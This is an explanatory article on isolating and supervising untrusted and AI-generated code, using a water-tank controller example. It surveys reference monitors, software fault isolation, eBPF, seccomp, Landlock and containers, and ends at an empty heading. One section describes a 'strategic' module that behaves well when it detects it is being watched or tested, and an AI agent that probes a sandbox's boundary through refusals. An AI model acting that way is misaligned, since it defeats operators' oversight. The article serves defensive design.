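# Sandboxing and supervising third-party and AI-generated code modules

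## The host, the module and the supervisor

Sandboxing means running a program inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits what the program can read, write, call or contact. Supervision means watching the program while it runs, stopping it when it misbehaves, and then restarting or replacing it. Operators use the two together for code they did not write and do not fully trust, such as browser plug-ins, device drivers, suppliers' libraries and, increasingly, AI-generated programs.

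A water tank, for example, has a controller and a valve on its inlet pipe, and households downstream draw water out at a rate that nobody controls. The controller loads an outside module, which reads a level sensor and returns a whole number from 0 (valve shut) to 100 (fully open) every 100 milliseconds. The controller then moves the valve. The controller is the host, the system that loads the module and has to keep working whatever the module does. The supervisor is a trusted component that starts, watches, stops and restarts the module. The supervisor's monitor observes the module's actions and checks them against a policy.

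The interface is very narrow. The module takes one reading and returns one number, 864,000 times a day, but it can still harm the host in at least six ways.

- It can crash. No new setting arrives, and if the module shares a process with the host, the host may go down with it.
- It can hang, for example in a loop that never ends. For the first 100 milliseconds this looks the same as a slow calculation.
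- It can corrupt memory, say by writing past the end of its own array into the place where the host keeps the valve position.
- It can exhaust memory, disk space or processor time, so that the host misses its own deadlines even though the module never touched the host's data.
- It can leak data. A record of the water level shows when the households are awake and when they are away.
- It can return a harmful setting. With the tank nearly full, 100 is a valid number and a flood.

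The harmful setting is the difficult case because the module breaks no access rule by returning it. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, points out that a program must use system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel, for anything other than computing, such as opening a file. System calls are therefore a good place for a guard. But a module needs no system call to loop forever or to choose a setting of 100 when the tank is full, and a module inside the host's process needs none to overwrite the host's memory. A guard on system calls therefore cannot prevent several of the six harms.

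### The part that has to work

Any guarantee against these harms depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) contrasts it with a much larger amount of hardware and software that can misbehave without affecting security. A component is called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust.

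For the tank, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the operating system's kernel, the supervisor, the code that drives the valve, and any sensor whose reading the supervisor uses to judge the module. The purpose of the arrangement is to keep the module outside the trusted computing base.

A small trusted part can supervise a large untrusted one when answers are easier to check than to produce. Lampson and colleagues rely on this asymmetry for access decisions. Gathering the information that justifies a decision may take database searches and messages to distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can then check it, so only the checker needs to be trusted. Similarly, the tank module might run an elaborate forecast of demand to choose its setting, while a few lines of arithmetic can check whether that setting would overfill the tank within the next minute. Those lines cannot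 determine whether the setting was the best one available, and a small trusted base helps much less where checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

Lampson and colleagues want a system to be "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted component fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted but never grants access it should have refused. A file server that wrongly refuses a request inconveniences a user, but a tank controller that refuses every proposal leaves the valve at its last setting, and if that was 80 the water may keep rising. Refusal in a physical process therefore amounts to choosing a setting, so some trusted component has to be able to choose a better one. Lampson and colleagues say in a footnote that their access control model is less useful for availability, and they leave aside where information flows after a program has read it. Hangs and resource exhaustion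 fall under the first limitation, and many leaks fall under the second.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the standard rule for deciding what an untrusted program may access, called least privilege. Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question about misuse comes up.

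The tank module needs only the level reading and a place to write its proposed valve setting. It does not need files, a network or contact with other programs. It does not need access to the valve either, because the host moves it. If the module drove the valve directly, the supervisor would have no chance to reject a bad setting.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise basing access on permission rather than exclusion. In practice, this means using an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or operations with everything else refused. Their reason is that a missing entry in an allowlist breaks the program and somebody notices, whereas everything appears to work, possibly for years, when an entry is missing from a list of forbidden operations.

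Krzyzanowski describes why this rule is hard to apply: the sandbox must block unnecessary operations while the program still functions correctly, including side tasks such as logging errors. A policy based on watching the tank module on ordinary days may well omit the log file that the module opens only when a sensor reading makes no sense. The sandbox would then block the module from logging the error when an engineer would want to read about it.

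Least privilege alone does not prevent leaks, because the module needs the data that it might leak. Preventing them requires a stronger property that Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, in which a borrowed program has access to data but cannot release it. They distinguish this from complete isolation, in which no information or control flows between compartments. The tank cannot be completely isolated, because a number has to come out every 100 milliseconds.

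### The reference monitor

The classic account of how to enforce these limits is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson objected that the designers of the systems then on sale had assumed a benign environment, so the controls were built to contain accidents. He assumed a malicious user who has legitimate access to the machine, can write and run arbitrary programs on it, and tries to take it over. A host that runs untrusted code is in much the same position as Anderson's shared machine.

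His answer was the reference monitor, the idea that the system should check every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized kinds of reference. Anderson pictures the list as a matrix with the acting parties in rows and the things they act on in columns. For the tank it is short:

| | Level reading | Proposed setting | Valve | The module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
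| Module | read | write | none | none |
| Supervisor | read | read | none | start, stop |
| Host | read | read, once accepted | move | none |

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a matrix. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can grant itself any access. The system must invoke it on every reference; if some programs bypass the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether the first two requirements hold.

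Anderson then applied them to a real product, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware had a register that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the mechanism was not always in force. Even if the operating system did the checking itself, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Anderson thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system was not protected against tampering.

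Anderson did not accept that testing would find enough holes to justify relaxing the size requirement, which is the requirement engineers are most tempted to relax. A team of hired attackers can report the flaws it finds, but if it finds none, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

A supervisor's monitor counts as a reference monitor only if it meets all three requirements, and much monitoring software does not. A program that reads logs a minute after the event may be useful, but it isn't a reference monitor because the action went ahead without its approval. Even a perfect reference monitor checks only whether the module may write a number. The policy must separately specify whether a value such as 100 is sensible for the water.

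### Four assumptions about the module

The required strength of the boundary depends on what the operator assumes about the module. Four assumptions are common, ranging from the weakest adversary to the strongest.

The mildest assumption is that the module is buggy but not malicious. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) describes Nooks, a system built on this assumption to isolate an operating system from failures in its drivers. Drivers accounted for 85% of recently reported Windows XP failures at the time. In an outline of the project, Swift, Martin and colleagues state that they are "interested in reliability, not security" and do not try to prevent every fault. That is a sensible position against bugs. The system must keep ordinary errors within a fault domain, the region of memory and resources that confines them, and the host must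 recover. This guarantee can be statistical, because bugs are not deliberate attempts to get around the isolation.

The next assumption is that the module was written honestly but hostile input can exploit it. Suppose the level readings arrive over a network, and an attacker sends a malformed one that triggers a memory error and lets them run their own code inside the module. The failure is now chosen rather than random, so the operator needs a guarantee that even after a complete takeover, the attacker can do only what the module was allowed to do. Least privilege provides most of this protection, because a module that could never reach the network is of little use to someone who wants to attack other machines from it. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against relying here on tools meant for accidental failures. They argue that a mechanism that prevents mistakes has little value as protection if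 a user can deliberately bypass it.

The module may also be malicious by design. Anderson worried about the "trap door", a hidden function that someone inserts during development and a malicious user later activates to suspend the security controls. He wrote that when the manufacturer maintains the software, the customer cannot certify that it contains no trap doors. With a malicious module, the required guarantee must hold from the first instruction, whatever program the module contains. It must also cover the module's ordinary output, since a malicious author could do all the damage through valid valve settings. The supervisor cannot rely on the module's reports about its own health either, because the module may commit Byzantine faults, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send false or conflicting messages.

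The strongest assumption is that the module is strategic, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it infers about being watched, tested or restrained. This is not sharply distinct from a trap door, since a trap door that opens on a certain date also behaves well under most tests. The difference is how much the operator can learn from experience. A thousand quiet hours on a test rig are decent evidence about a buggy module, but they show only how a strategic module behaves on a test rig. The guarantee therefore has to come from limits that hold for every action open to the module at every moment, not from a record of good conduct. Those actions include using a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing.

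Planning for the strategic module is roughly enough to contain the other three as well, but it isn't enough to keep the service running. A supervisor that kills the module at the first irregularity works well against malice but badly with a driver that has a brief fault once an hour, and the households want water in both cases. Stronger boundaries also take more processor time and engineering effort.

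### Generated code and the agent that writes it

Which assumption fits a module that an AI model wrote? The question runs together two things that need different treatment.

Generated code doesn't change after the model produces it. An engineer can therefore read the tank module, run analysis tools over it, test it, and record a cryptographic fingerprint so that the supervisor loads only that version. Anderson similarly argued that the builders of a secure system must either certify that the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, has no trap doors or be able to check its output independently. By the same reasoning, an operator can accept a module without first settling what the model is like, provided that the check on the module is good enough.

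That proviso is hard to meet, because no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do, and people read long programs badly. Fixed code can also be strategic in a limited way, if it contains a branch that runs when it detects a test. But a person or model had to write that branch in advance, and a reader might find it in the code. If a model wrote the code and nobody has examined it, it seems an operator should assume at least that it is "exploitable by hostile input".

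An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, writing code, executing it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. When a sandbox refuses a request from the fixed tank module, the module follows whatever error path its code contains. An agent instead reads the error message and may try something else, so each refusal also gives it information about the sandbox's boundary. A reviewer who inspects the agent's latest program learns little about the next one.

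If an agent writes the tank's module once and is then no longer involved, the operator has a fixed text to check. But if the agent stays connected and rewrites the module whenever the level drifts, every revision is a new module, and the untrusted party includes the agent and every tool it can use. Code that fetches more code while it runs, or gets instructions from a model, belongs in the same category as a connected agent, however short and harmless it looks.

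### How the methods share the work

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) lists four ways to make a system dependable: preventing faults, removing them, forecasting them and tolerating them. Reading the module's code before loading it is an attempt to remove faults. Isolation, monitoring, restart and fallback are mostly ways to tolerate them, and each covers something the others miss. Isolation limits what the module can access, which deals with corrupted memory, exhausted resources and the more direct leaks. Monitoring checks what the module does with the access it has, including the number it returns. A watchdog, which is a timer that acts when an expected sign of health doesn't arrive, catches hangs. Restart brings back a module that has failed by accident, but it doesn't help with one that is harmful every time it runs. A simpler,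 trusted fallback controller sets the valve while the module is down or when its output is no longer acceptable.

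## Confining a module inside the host's own process

The obvious way to isolate a module is to run it in its own process. Each process has a separate address space, a private set of memory addresses, and the processor's memory hardware stops code in one process from touching another's data. The drawback is that calls between processes are slow. To call a function in another process, the host enters the kernel, copies the arguments across, saves its registers (the few dozen storage slots in the processor that instructions work on), switches address spaces and leaves the kernel again. The reply repeats these steps. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues timed this on a DECstation workstation in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). An ordinary procedure call took 0.10 microseconds, while sending one byte to another process and getting an answer took 204.72 microseconds.

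The tank controller could tolerate that delay, since one such call every 100 milliseconds takes up only 0.2% of the time. But suppose the host vets each proposal by calling the module on 10,000 simulated patterns of demand. On the DECstation, those calls would take about two seconds between processes, twenty times as long as the host has, and one millisecond as procedure calls. Some real programs make even more calls. Wahbe and colleagues tested the POSTGRES database, where one query called user-written functions more than a million times. The overhead remains on newer machines. Android runs its media codecs in a separate process, and Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, put the resulting overhead for audio encoding at roughly 50%.

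Loading the module straight into the host's process makes calls cheap again, but then a stray write can land on the valve position. Software fault isolation keeps the module in the host's address space and changes its machine code so that it cannot reach outside its fault domain. Tan (2017), in *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, states the policy exactly. The module gets a data region D and a code region C, plus a set E of outside addresses where trusted services begin. None of the three overlap, and two rules apply:

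- Every address the module reads or writes must lie in D.
- Every address it jumps to must lie in C or E.

The module cannot rewrite its own code, because C lies outside D. It also cannot write new instructions into its data and run them, because D lies outside both C and E.

Tan calls the usual way of enforcing these rules an inlined reference monitor. It is Anderson's reference monitor with the checks placed inside the module, beside each dangerous instruction. This makes the checks fast but seems to conflict with Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof, since untrusted code surrounds every check.

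### Masking an address

Wahbe and colleagues divided the process's memory into segments, aligned so that all addresses in a segment share the same upper bits. Each module gets one segment for code and one for data. Before the module runs, a tool can check any instruction that contains a fixed address. The unsafe instructions are writes and jumps that take their address from a register, because that address depends on what happens at run time.

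One remedy is to compare the upper bits of the address before each unsafe instruction and stop the module if they are wrong. This adds four instructions and identifies the faulty instruction, which helps with debugging. Another remedy, which Wahbe and colleagues call sandboxing the address, adds only two instructions because it overwrites the upper bits with the correct ones without checking them first.

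Suppose the module's data segment runs from 0x20000000 to 0x20FFFFFF, the host keeps the valve position at 0x1000A4F8, and a bug in the module produces exactly that address for a write:

```
address the module computed       0x1000A4F8
AND with the mask 0x00FFFFFF      0x0000A4F8
OR with the segment 0x20000000    0x2000A4F8
```

The write lands in the module's own memory, and the valve position doesn't change. The two steps leave a correct address such as 0x2000A4F8 unchanged, so working code behaves as before. But masking doesn't report the error. The module may have just overwritten one of its own variables and may then return 100 for a full tank, so the supervisor still has to check the number.

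The module could also jump straight to the write and skip the two instructions. The scheme therefore sends every unsafe write through a dedicated register that only the inserted instructions may change. After such a jump, the register still holds an address from an earlier masking, so the write stays inside the segment. The scheme needs five dedicated registers. On a processor with 32, taking these away from the compiler slowed programs by only 0.4% on average.

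Many instructions add a small fixed offset to the address in the register, and masking the sum would take a third instruction. Wahbe and colleagues masked only the register and put guard zones, which are ranges of addresses with no memory mapped to them, on both sides of each segment. The offset on their MIPS processor could be at most 64 kilobytes in either direction, so an access that overshoots the segment hits a guard zone and the hardware stops it.

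Masks don't restrict system calls, so a module in the host's process could close a file the host needs without writing to any forbidden address. The prototype therefore replaced each of the module's system calls with a call to trusted code that checks whether the system call is allowed. An infinite loop doesn't break either of Tan's rules, so the host also needs a timer to interrupt the module.

A modified compiler inserted the masks, and a separate verifier checked the finished machine code when the host loaded it. This keeps the compiler, which is a huge program, out of the trusted computing base. The compiler's mistakes can't break the isolation as long as the verifier rejects code with missing masks. The same verifier works for code from a supplier, an attacker or an AI model.

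The masks added an average of 4.3% to the running time of the test programs. A call from one fault domain to another took 1.11 microseconds on the DECstation, so the tank's 10,000 simulated calls would take 11 milliseconds and fit within the period. On four POSTGRES queries, the isolation added 1.7% to 5.7%, compared with an estimated 19% to 39% for separate processes.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the host and the module call each other. Wahbe and colleagues give a formula:

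```
savings = (1 − r) × tc − h × td
```

Here tc is the share of time spent on crossings when the module has its own process, td is the share spent running the module's code, h is the overhead of the masks, and r is the time a software crossing takes relative to a crossing between processes. On the DECstation r was about 0.005. For the tank with its single call per period, tc is 0.2%. If the module computes for half of each period, the masks take about 2.2% of the total time and the faster crossings save 0.2%, so a separate process would be faster. With thousands of calls per period, confining the module inside the host's process would be faster.

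The 4.3% overhead is for a weaker policy than Tan's full one. It covers writes and jumps but not reads, so the module can still read anything in the host's process. When Wahbe and colleagues also masked reads, the overhead rose to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on a DEC Alpha. Masking only writes is reasonable for a module that is merely buggy, but not for one that may be malicious when the host keeps household records in the same process.

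### Native Client and WebAssembly

Google's Native Client brought software fault isolation to a wide audience by shipping with Chrome. It let websites supply add-ons as machine code, and Netflix once required one. Instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, unlike those on the 1993 machines, so a jump into the middle of an instruction could make the processor read its bytes as different instructions that the verifier never examined. Native Client prevented this by padding the code into fixed-size bundles and masking every computed jump so that it could land only at the start of a bundle. Google has since deprecated the project.

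With WebAssembly, now the usual choice for software sandboxing, the module arrives as portable bytecode rather than machine code. The host validates the bytecode and compiles it for its own processor, and the compiled code can use only the module's own block of memory. Cloudflare and Fastly use WebAssembly to run customers' programs on their servers.

Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, objects that WebAssembly usually puts the compiler back into the trusted computing base. The fastest WebAssembly systems use LLVM, a collection of compiler tools with more than two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that produce wrong machine code. Cranelift, a smaller compiler, has about 200,000 lines but generates slower code. WebAssembly doesn't strictly require a trusted compiler, since researchers have built verifiers for Cranelift's output, but Yedidia argues that such a verifier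 is more complex, slower and tied to one compiler.

WebAssembly has an advantage for a supervisor because its specification requires a module to stop when it tries to access memory outside its own, whereas masking silently redirects the access. In the tank example, the supervisor would learn of the bug as soon as the module attempted the bad write and could switch to the fallback controller, instead of waiting for a faulty valve setting that might look normal.

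### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Yedidia's own system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), returns to machine code and masking. It was designed for ARM64, the processor family in most phones and recent Apple computers. ARM64 instructions all have the same length. Each module gets a 4 GiB region that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB. Since 4 GiB is 2^32 bytes, the upper 32 bits of an address identify the region and the lower 32 bits give the position within it.

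LFI reserves the register x21 for the start of the region and x18 for an address that is always inside it. A single instruction replaces the two in the 1993 scheme:

```
add x18, x21, w5, uxtw
```

The instruction adds only the lower 32 bits of register x5 to the start address of the region and puts the result in x18. If the region starts at 0x0000000700000000 and x5 holds 0x000000031000A4F8, x18 becomes 0x000000071000A4F8. The processor can also do this addition as part of many ordinary reads and writes, and in the simplest cases the protection then adds no time.

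The verifier for this scheme is short because it is essentially an instruction allowlist. Apart from special cases such as the stack, an instruction may not write to x21, may change x18 only with the addition above, and may use only x18 as a memory address. System call instructions are not on the list, so the module has to go through a trusted runtime, which loads the module and calls the kernel on its behalf. In the 2024 version, the core of the verifier had 300 lines of code, though it relied on a larger outside tool to decode instructions. The verifier processed 34 megabytes of code a second.

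With reads, writes and jumps all confined, Yedidia measured an average overhead of 6.4% on an Apple M1 and 7.3% on a Google cloud server. The worst program on the M1 slowed by 17%. Yedidia and colleagues later tested newer machines, one of them an Intel-type processor from AMD. Their results and those from 1993 come from different benchmark programs, so the comparison is rough:

| | Writes and jumps only | Reads as well |
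|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues, DECstation | 4.3% | 21.8% |
| Wahbe and colleagues, DEC Alpha | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Yedidia and colleagues, Apple M2 | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| Yedidia and colleagues, AMD Ryzen | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The main gain since 1993, shown in the right-hand column, is that keeping the module from reading the host's secrets now slows it by about 7%, down from around a fifth. On the AMD processor, most of the slowdown comes from the bundles that variable-length instructions require, so leaving reads unprotected gains an operator little speed.

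LFI's developers report that it has a third to a tenth of the overhead of the leading WebAssembly systems. They ran these comparisons themselves, and only 7 of the 14 benchmark programs in the 2024 tests could run under WebAssembly, so I would treat the exact ratio with some caution.

### Checking every accepted instruction

LFI is safe only if its allowlist contains no instruction with an unexpected side effect. Earlier versions allowed some instructions that could change registers in ways the designers had not anticipated. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) set out to prove mathematically that the allowlist contains no such instructions.

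LFI avoids having to judge arbitrary code by accepting only modules made up of instructions on an allowed list. These instructions can appear in any order, so the proof can treat each one separately. Native Client's verifier, in contrast, had to recognize a particular pair of instructions that together made a jump safe.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia first wrote down an invariant, a condition that should hold before every instruction. It requires x21 to hold the start of the region, x18 and the stack pointer to lie in the region or slightly beyond it, and the address of the next instruction to lie in the region. For each permitted instruction they then proved that if the invariant holds beforehand, two things follow:

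- The instruction cannot successfully read, write or execute anything outside the region.
- Afterwards either the invariant holds again or the module has stopped running.

If the runtime starts the module in a state that satisfies the invariant, then by induction the invariant holds after every instruction the module runs.

An ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran LFI's verifier on all of them and kept those it accepted. For each of these, a program took the instruction's meaning from a formal specification of the processor and used a solver to search for values that would violate a stated condition. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of two variants of LFI. They found some errors and gaps in LFI's written specification and, after clarifying these, found no bugs.

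This is much stronger evidence of security than a failure to break in, which Anderson rightly refused to accept as proof. It covers every program the verifier could accept, including those written by someone who has studied it. It doesn't cover the runtime, which Sotoudeh and Yedidia assume to be correct. They also left out race conditions, where the outcome depends on the timing of several threads, and the Intel-type version, which permits too many sequences for the same exhaustive check to be feasible. The proof also relies on the processor's specification, so the guarantee may not hold on a chip that departs from it.

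### LFI in LLVM and in Linux drivers

LFI has since moved from a research prototype into LLVM. LLVM 22.1.0 included documentation for it, and ARM64 support is in place, but support for Intel-type processors is at an earlier stage. Developers merged an initial version for LLVM 23, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Merges x86 LFI "Lightweight Fault Isolation" Target For In-Process Sandboxing*, but LLVM's current documentation marks the rewriting of memory accesses on those processors as not yet implemented. If an operator compiled the tank module for such a processor with this version alone, the module's jumps would be confined and its system calls redirected, but it could still overwrite the valve position.

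The ARM64 version in LLVM also differs from the one in the 2025 proof: it uses registers x27 and x28 instead of x21 and x18, and keeps the table of runtime calls in a different place. The principle is the same, but somebody would need to repeat the proof for the new layout. LLVM supplies only the compiler part. The verifier and runtime come from the separate LFI project, and without them a host has no boundary against a module from an untrusted builder.

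The most ambitious use so far is Kage, an experimental part of the Linux kernel that runs drivers in LFI sandboxes. The drivers keep the kernel's address space and hardware privileges, but the masks confine them to part of its memory. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes LFI as designed to contain even arbitrarily malicious code, whereas Nooks, a driver isolation system from 2003, was designed to contain only accidental faults.

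A driver has a much wider interface than the tank module. It calls many kernel functions and passes them pointers (memory addresses), which the kernel cannot trust if the driver is hostile. Kage uses type information already in the kernel to check the form of each call. It also replaces kernel pointers with opaque handles, tokens that the kernel can look up but the driver cannot use as addresses.

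In a summary for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, Yedidia wrote that the prototype could run simple computational modules, but that support for hardware access, shared buffers and interrupts was still to come. Many devices, such as network cards, can also write to memory directly, and the masks in a driver's code do not affect those writes. Kage is meant to restrict device writes with the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach.

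Press reports on the talk go further than the summary. Linux Journal's *Google's Kage Project Rethinks Linux Kernel Security With Isolated Device Drivers* mentions early prototypes with storage, network and Wi-Fi drivers. ilSoftware.it's *Google Kage mette i driver Linux in sandbox* attributes these to VKage, an extension that combines Kage with VirtIO, a standard interface for virtual devices. This probably explains why the reports and the summary differ. Both reports describe the work as experimental, with performance and graphics drivers still open questions. Kage therefore demonstrates that a kernel can load and run LFI modules, and apparently that some real kinds of driver can work this way, but how much the isolation affects performance on a busy machine remains to be shown.

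### Proving the module safe before loading it

Masking makes bad addresses harmless if the module produces them. The alternative is to prove beforehand that it won't, and then run it without checks.

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the host publishes a safety policy, for example that every memory access stays within given bounds. The module's author sends the module with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out from the code itself what needs proving, and a small checker checks the proof step by step, so the host doesn't have to trust the author or the tools that found the proof. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is mechanical. Lampson and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry for access decisions.

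However, the host rejects every module without a valid proof, including many that are safe. If the tank module uses the level reading to pick an entry from a table, its author must prove that the reading can never point past the end of the table. Such proofs are manageable for a few dozen instructions, but nobody is likely to write them for a large C library.

Linux takes a more automatic approach with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network packets. A verifier in the kernel checks each program without needing a proof from the programmer. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each register could hold. It rejects the program if it finds a path that might access memory out of bounds, use a register before giving it a value, or loop without end. It also rejects programs too complicated to analyze within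 a fixed limit. Programmers often have to rearrange correct code until the verifier accepts it.

For a supervisor, one clear benefit of verification over masking is that the kernel rejects a program that could loop forever instead of having to interrupt it later. But the analysis is intricate, and kernel developers have repeatedly had to fix errors that led the verifier to accept programs able to read or corrupt kernel memory. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default, and researchers have proposed adding run-time isolation to eBPF as a second barrier.

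LFI's verifier does not have to track register values, because the mask makes every value safe. The eBPF verifier relies on a long chain of reasoning about values, and if one step is wrong, there may be no run-time check left to catch the bad access. If the aim is only to protect the host's memory, I think a 7% slowdown is usually worth it to get a verifier simple enough to test on every instruction it accepts.

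### Where isolation inside the process fails

Even with a perfect verifier, LFI's sandbox would still depend on its runtime. The runtime opens files, starts new tasks and manages memory for its modules, so it amounts to a small operating system inside one process. If it wrongly opens a file for the tank module, the module can read that file without breaking any rule about memory addresses. In the public discussion of the proposal by Yedidia and colleagues, one participant said that without restrictions on system calls "any sandbox is mostly a fake". The developers replied that the runtime does restrict them, with a minimal policy built into the code. For Android they plan to ship a very small set of permitted calls, arguing that media codecs and similar libraries need few and that a short fixed policy is easy to audit.

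The host's own code is another weak point, and probably the one a developer is most likely to overlook. The masks confine the module's instructions but not the host's, which can write anywhere in the process. Suppose the controller uses the module's answer to look up a motor position in a table with 101 entries. If the module returns 5,000, the host reads far past the end of the table and moves the motor to whatever position that memory contains, although the module never left its sandbox. The danger is even greater if the host writes through a pointer from the module.

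RLBox, a C++ framework that Firefox uses to isolate libraries for fonts, XML and audio, deals with this by giving every value from the sandbox a "tainted" type. If the host's code uses such a value before a check has accepted it, the host won't compile. RLBox can't verify that the check is adequate. If a developer only tests that the valve setting is below 10,000, the code compiles but the table is still exposed. The host should also copy a value into its own memory before checking it, and then use only the copy, since the module may be able to change the original between the check and the use.

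A study of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, shows how easily experienced developers miss such checks. V8's heap sandbox protects billions of users. Its designers assumed that attackers will eventually gain control of the memory where JavaScript objects live. They put these objects in a separate region and removed direct pointers from it, so an object can refer to trusted data only through a protected table. The sandbox is therefore secure only if the trusted code treats everything it reads from the region as potentially false.

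Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) tested this in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the sandboxed memory, and altered values as trusted code loaded them, whereas ordinary testing tools feed a program strange inputs from outside. Their tool kept the alterations that led the engine into new parts of its code and used them as starting points for further ones. It found 19 security flaws that could let an attacker corrupt memory outside the sandbox, and they reported all of them to Google.

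None of the 19 flaws required a fault in a mask or a verifier, so they are not evidence against masking. They came from the size of the interface. V8's trusted code reads from the sandboxed region in a huge number of places, and any of them could contain a mistake. The tank controller accepts only one number from its module and can check it with a single comparison. A host that relies on isolation inside its process should therefore keep the interface as narrow as it can, even if that means passing less information.

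Correct code on both sides may still not prevent one kind of leak. To save time, modern processors guess what a program will do next and start executing it early. They discard the results of a wrong guess, but the discarded work leaves small traces in the processor's caches. These traces are in effect a covert channel, because a program that measures its own timing can sometimes use them to infer data it was never allowed to read. Spectre is the best-known family of such leaks. Yedidia describes LFI as hardened against basic Spectre attacks, which is a much weaker claim than the one about memory accesses. The 2025 proof doesn't cover these leaks, because it concerns the reads and writes that a program completes, not the traces of those the processor abandons.

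The tank module can do little harm this way if the controller's process contains nothing secret. If the same process holds billing records or the password for a remote server, masking reads is not enough to keep them from a malicious module. Chrome's developers had the same problem with web pages after Spectre became public in 2018, so they put different sites into separate processes.

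## Separate processes, containers and virtual machines

A module in its own process cannot read or write the host's memory, even if nobody has verified its machine code, but it can still affect the rest of the machine through system calls. The boundaries in this section differ mainly in which code handles those calls.

Suppose the tank module opens calibration.csv, a table that converts sensor readings to litres. The controller's disk also holds billing.csv, a list of the households' water use that the module should never read.

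In an ordinary process, the request goes directly to the kernel the host runs on. The kernel looks up the path, checks the file's permissions against the process's user account, and returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file in later calls. If the supervisor started the module under the host's account, a request for billing.csv also succeeds, even if none of the software has a bug. A separate account for the module prevents this, as long as every sensitive file has the correct permissions.

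Isolation here depends on the kernel being correct. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) counts roughly 340 system calls leading into tens of millions of lines of C. The module can't reach every line, but an exploitable error in a part it can reach may give it the kernel's privileges, and with them control of the billing file, the supervisor and the valve.

### Seccomp and Landlock

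Linux offers two ways to limit what a process can request from the kernel. The older one, seccomp, attaches a small filter program to the process. The kernel runs the filter before acting on each system call. Depending on the result, it allows the call, refuses it with an error, logs it, passes it to another process for a decision, or kills the calling process. If several filters give different results, the kernel applies the strictest result.

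A seccomp filter cannot allow a module to open calibration.csv while blocking billing.csv. It receives only the system call's number and arguments, and when a program opens a file, the path argument is a pointer to the path in memory. Filters may not follow pointers, because the module could change the path after the filter had read it. Refusing all calls that open files works for the tank, because the supervisor opens calibration.csv itself and passes the module the descriptor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes.

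Landlock can distinguish the files. It lets any process restrict itself, even one without special privileges (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A ruleset lists the kinds of access it governs, such as reading and writing files, and the kernel refuses all of these except where a rule permits them. If the only rule permits reading inside the module's own directory, the module can read calibration.csv but not billing.csv, even if the account's permissions would allow both. The process can add restrictions later but never remove them, and its child processes inherit them.

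Landlock supports fewer kinds of restriction on older kernels. It could not limit TCP connections until version 4 of its interface, or UDP traffic until version 10. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program drops any restrictions the kernel doesn't support and runs anyway. This makes sense for an application that protects its users against its own bugs. A supervisor loading untrusted code should instead refuse to start the module if the kernel doesn't support a restriction the supervisor relies on.

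Seccomp and Landlock reduce the number of places where a kernel bug matters, but a permitted call still runs the same kernel code. A module that exploits a bug in that code gains as much access as it would from an ordinary process.

### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux builds it from namespaces, each of which gives the group its own version of one kind of resource. The eight types of namespace cover process numbers, mounted filesystems, network interfaces, user identities, the host name, channels between processes, control groups and clocks. Control groups, or cgroups, limit the container's use of the machine's resources.

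When a module in a container opens calibration.csv, the host's kernel still handles the request, but it resolves the path from the container's own root directory. If the supervisor left billing.csv out of the container, the module should have no path to it. The operator only has to decide which files to put in the container, rather than remember to set a permission for every sensitive file.

The kernel and the program that sets up the container must still be correct. In 2024 and 2025, flaws in runc, the standard program for this job, let code in containers reach protected parts of the host's filesystem. According to shayon.dev, namespaces are "visibility walls, not security boundaries", because they don't protect the kernel that implements them.

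Container engines add a seccomp filter for this reason, but it is hard to make it strict. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needed 224. Docker, the best-known container engine, has to run almost anything, so its default filter blocks only about 40 to 50 calls.

### gVisor

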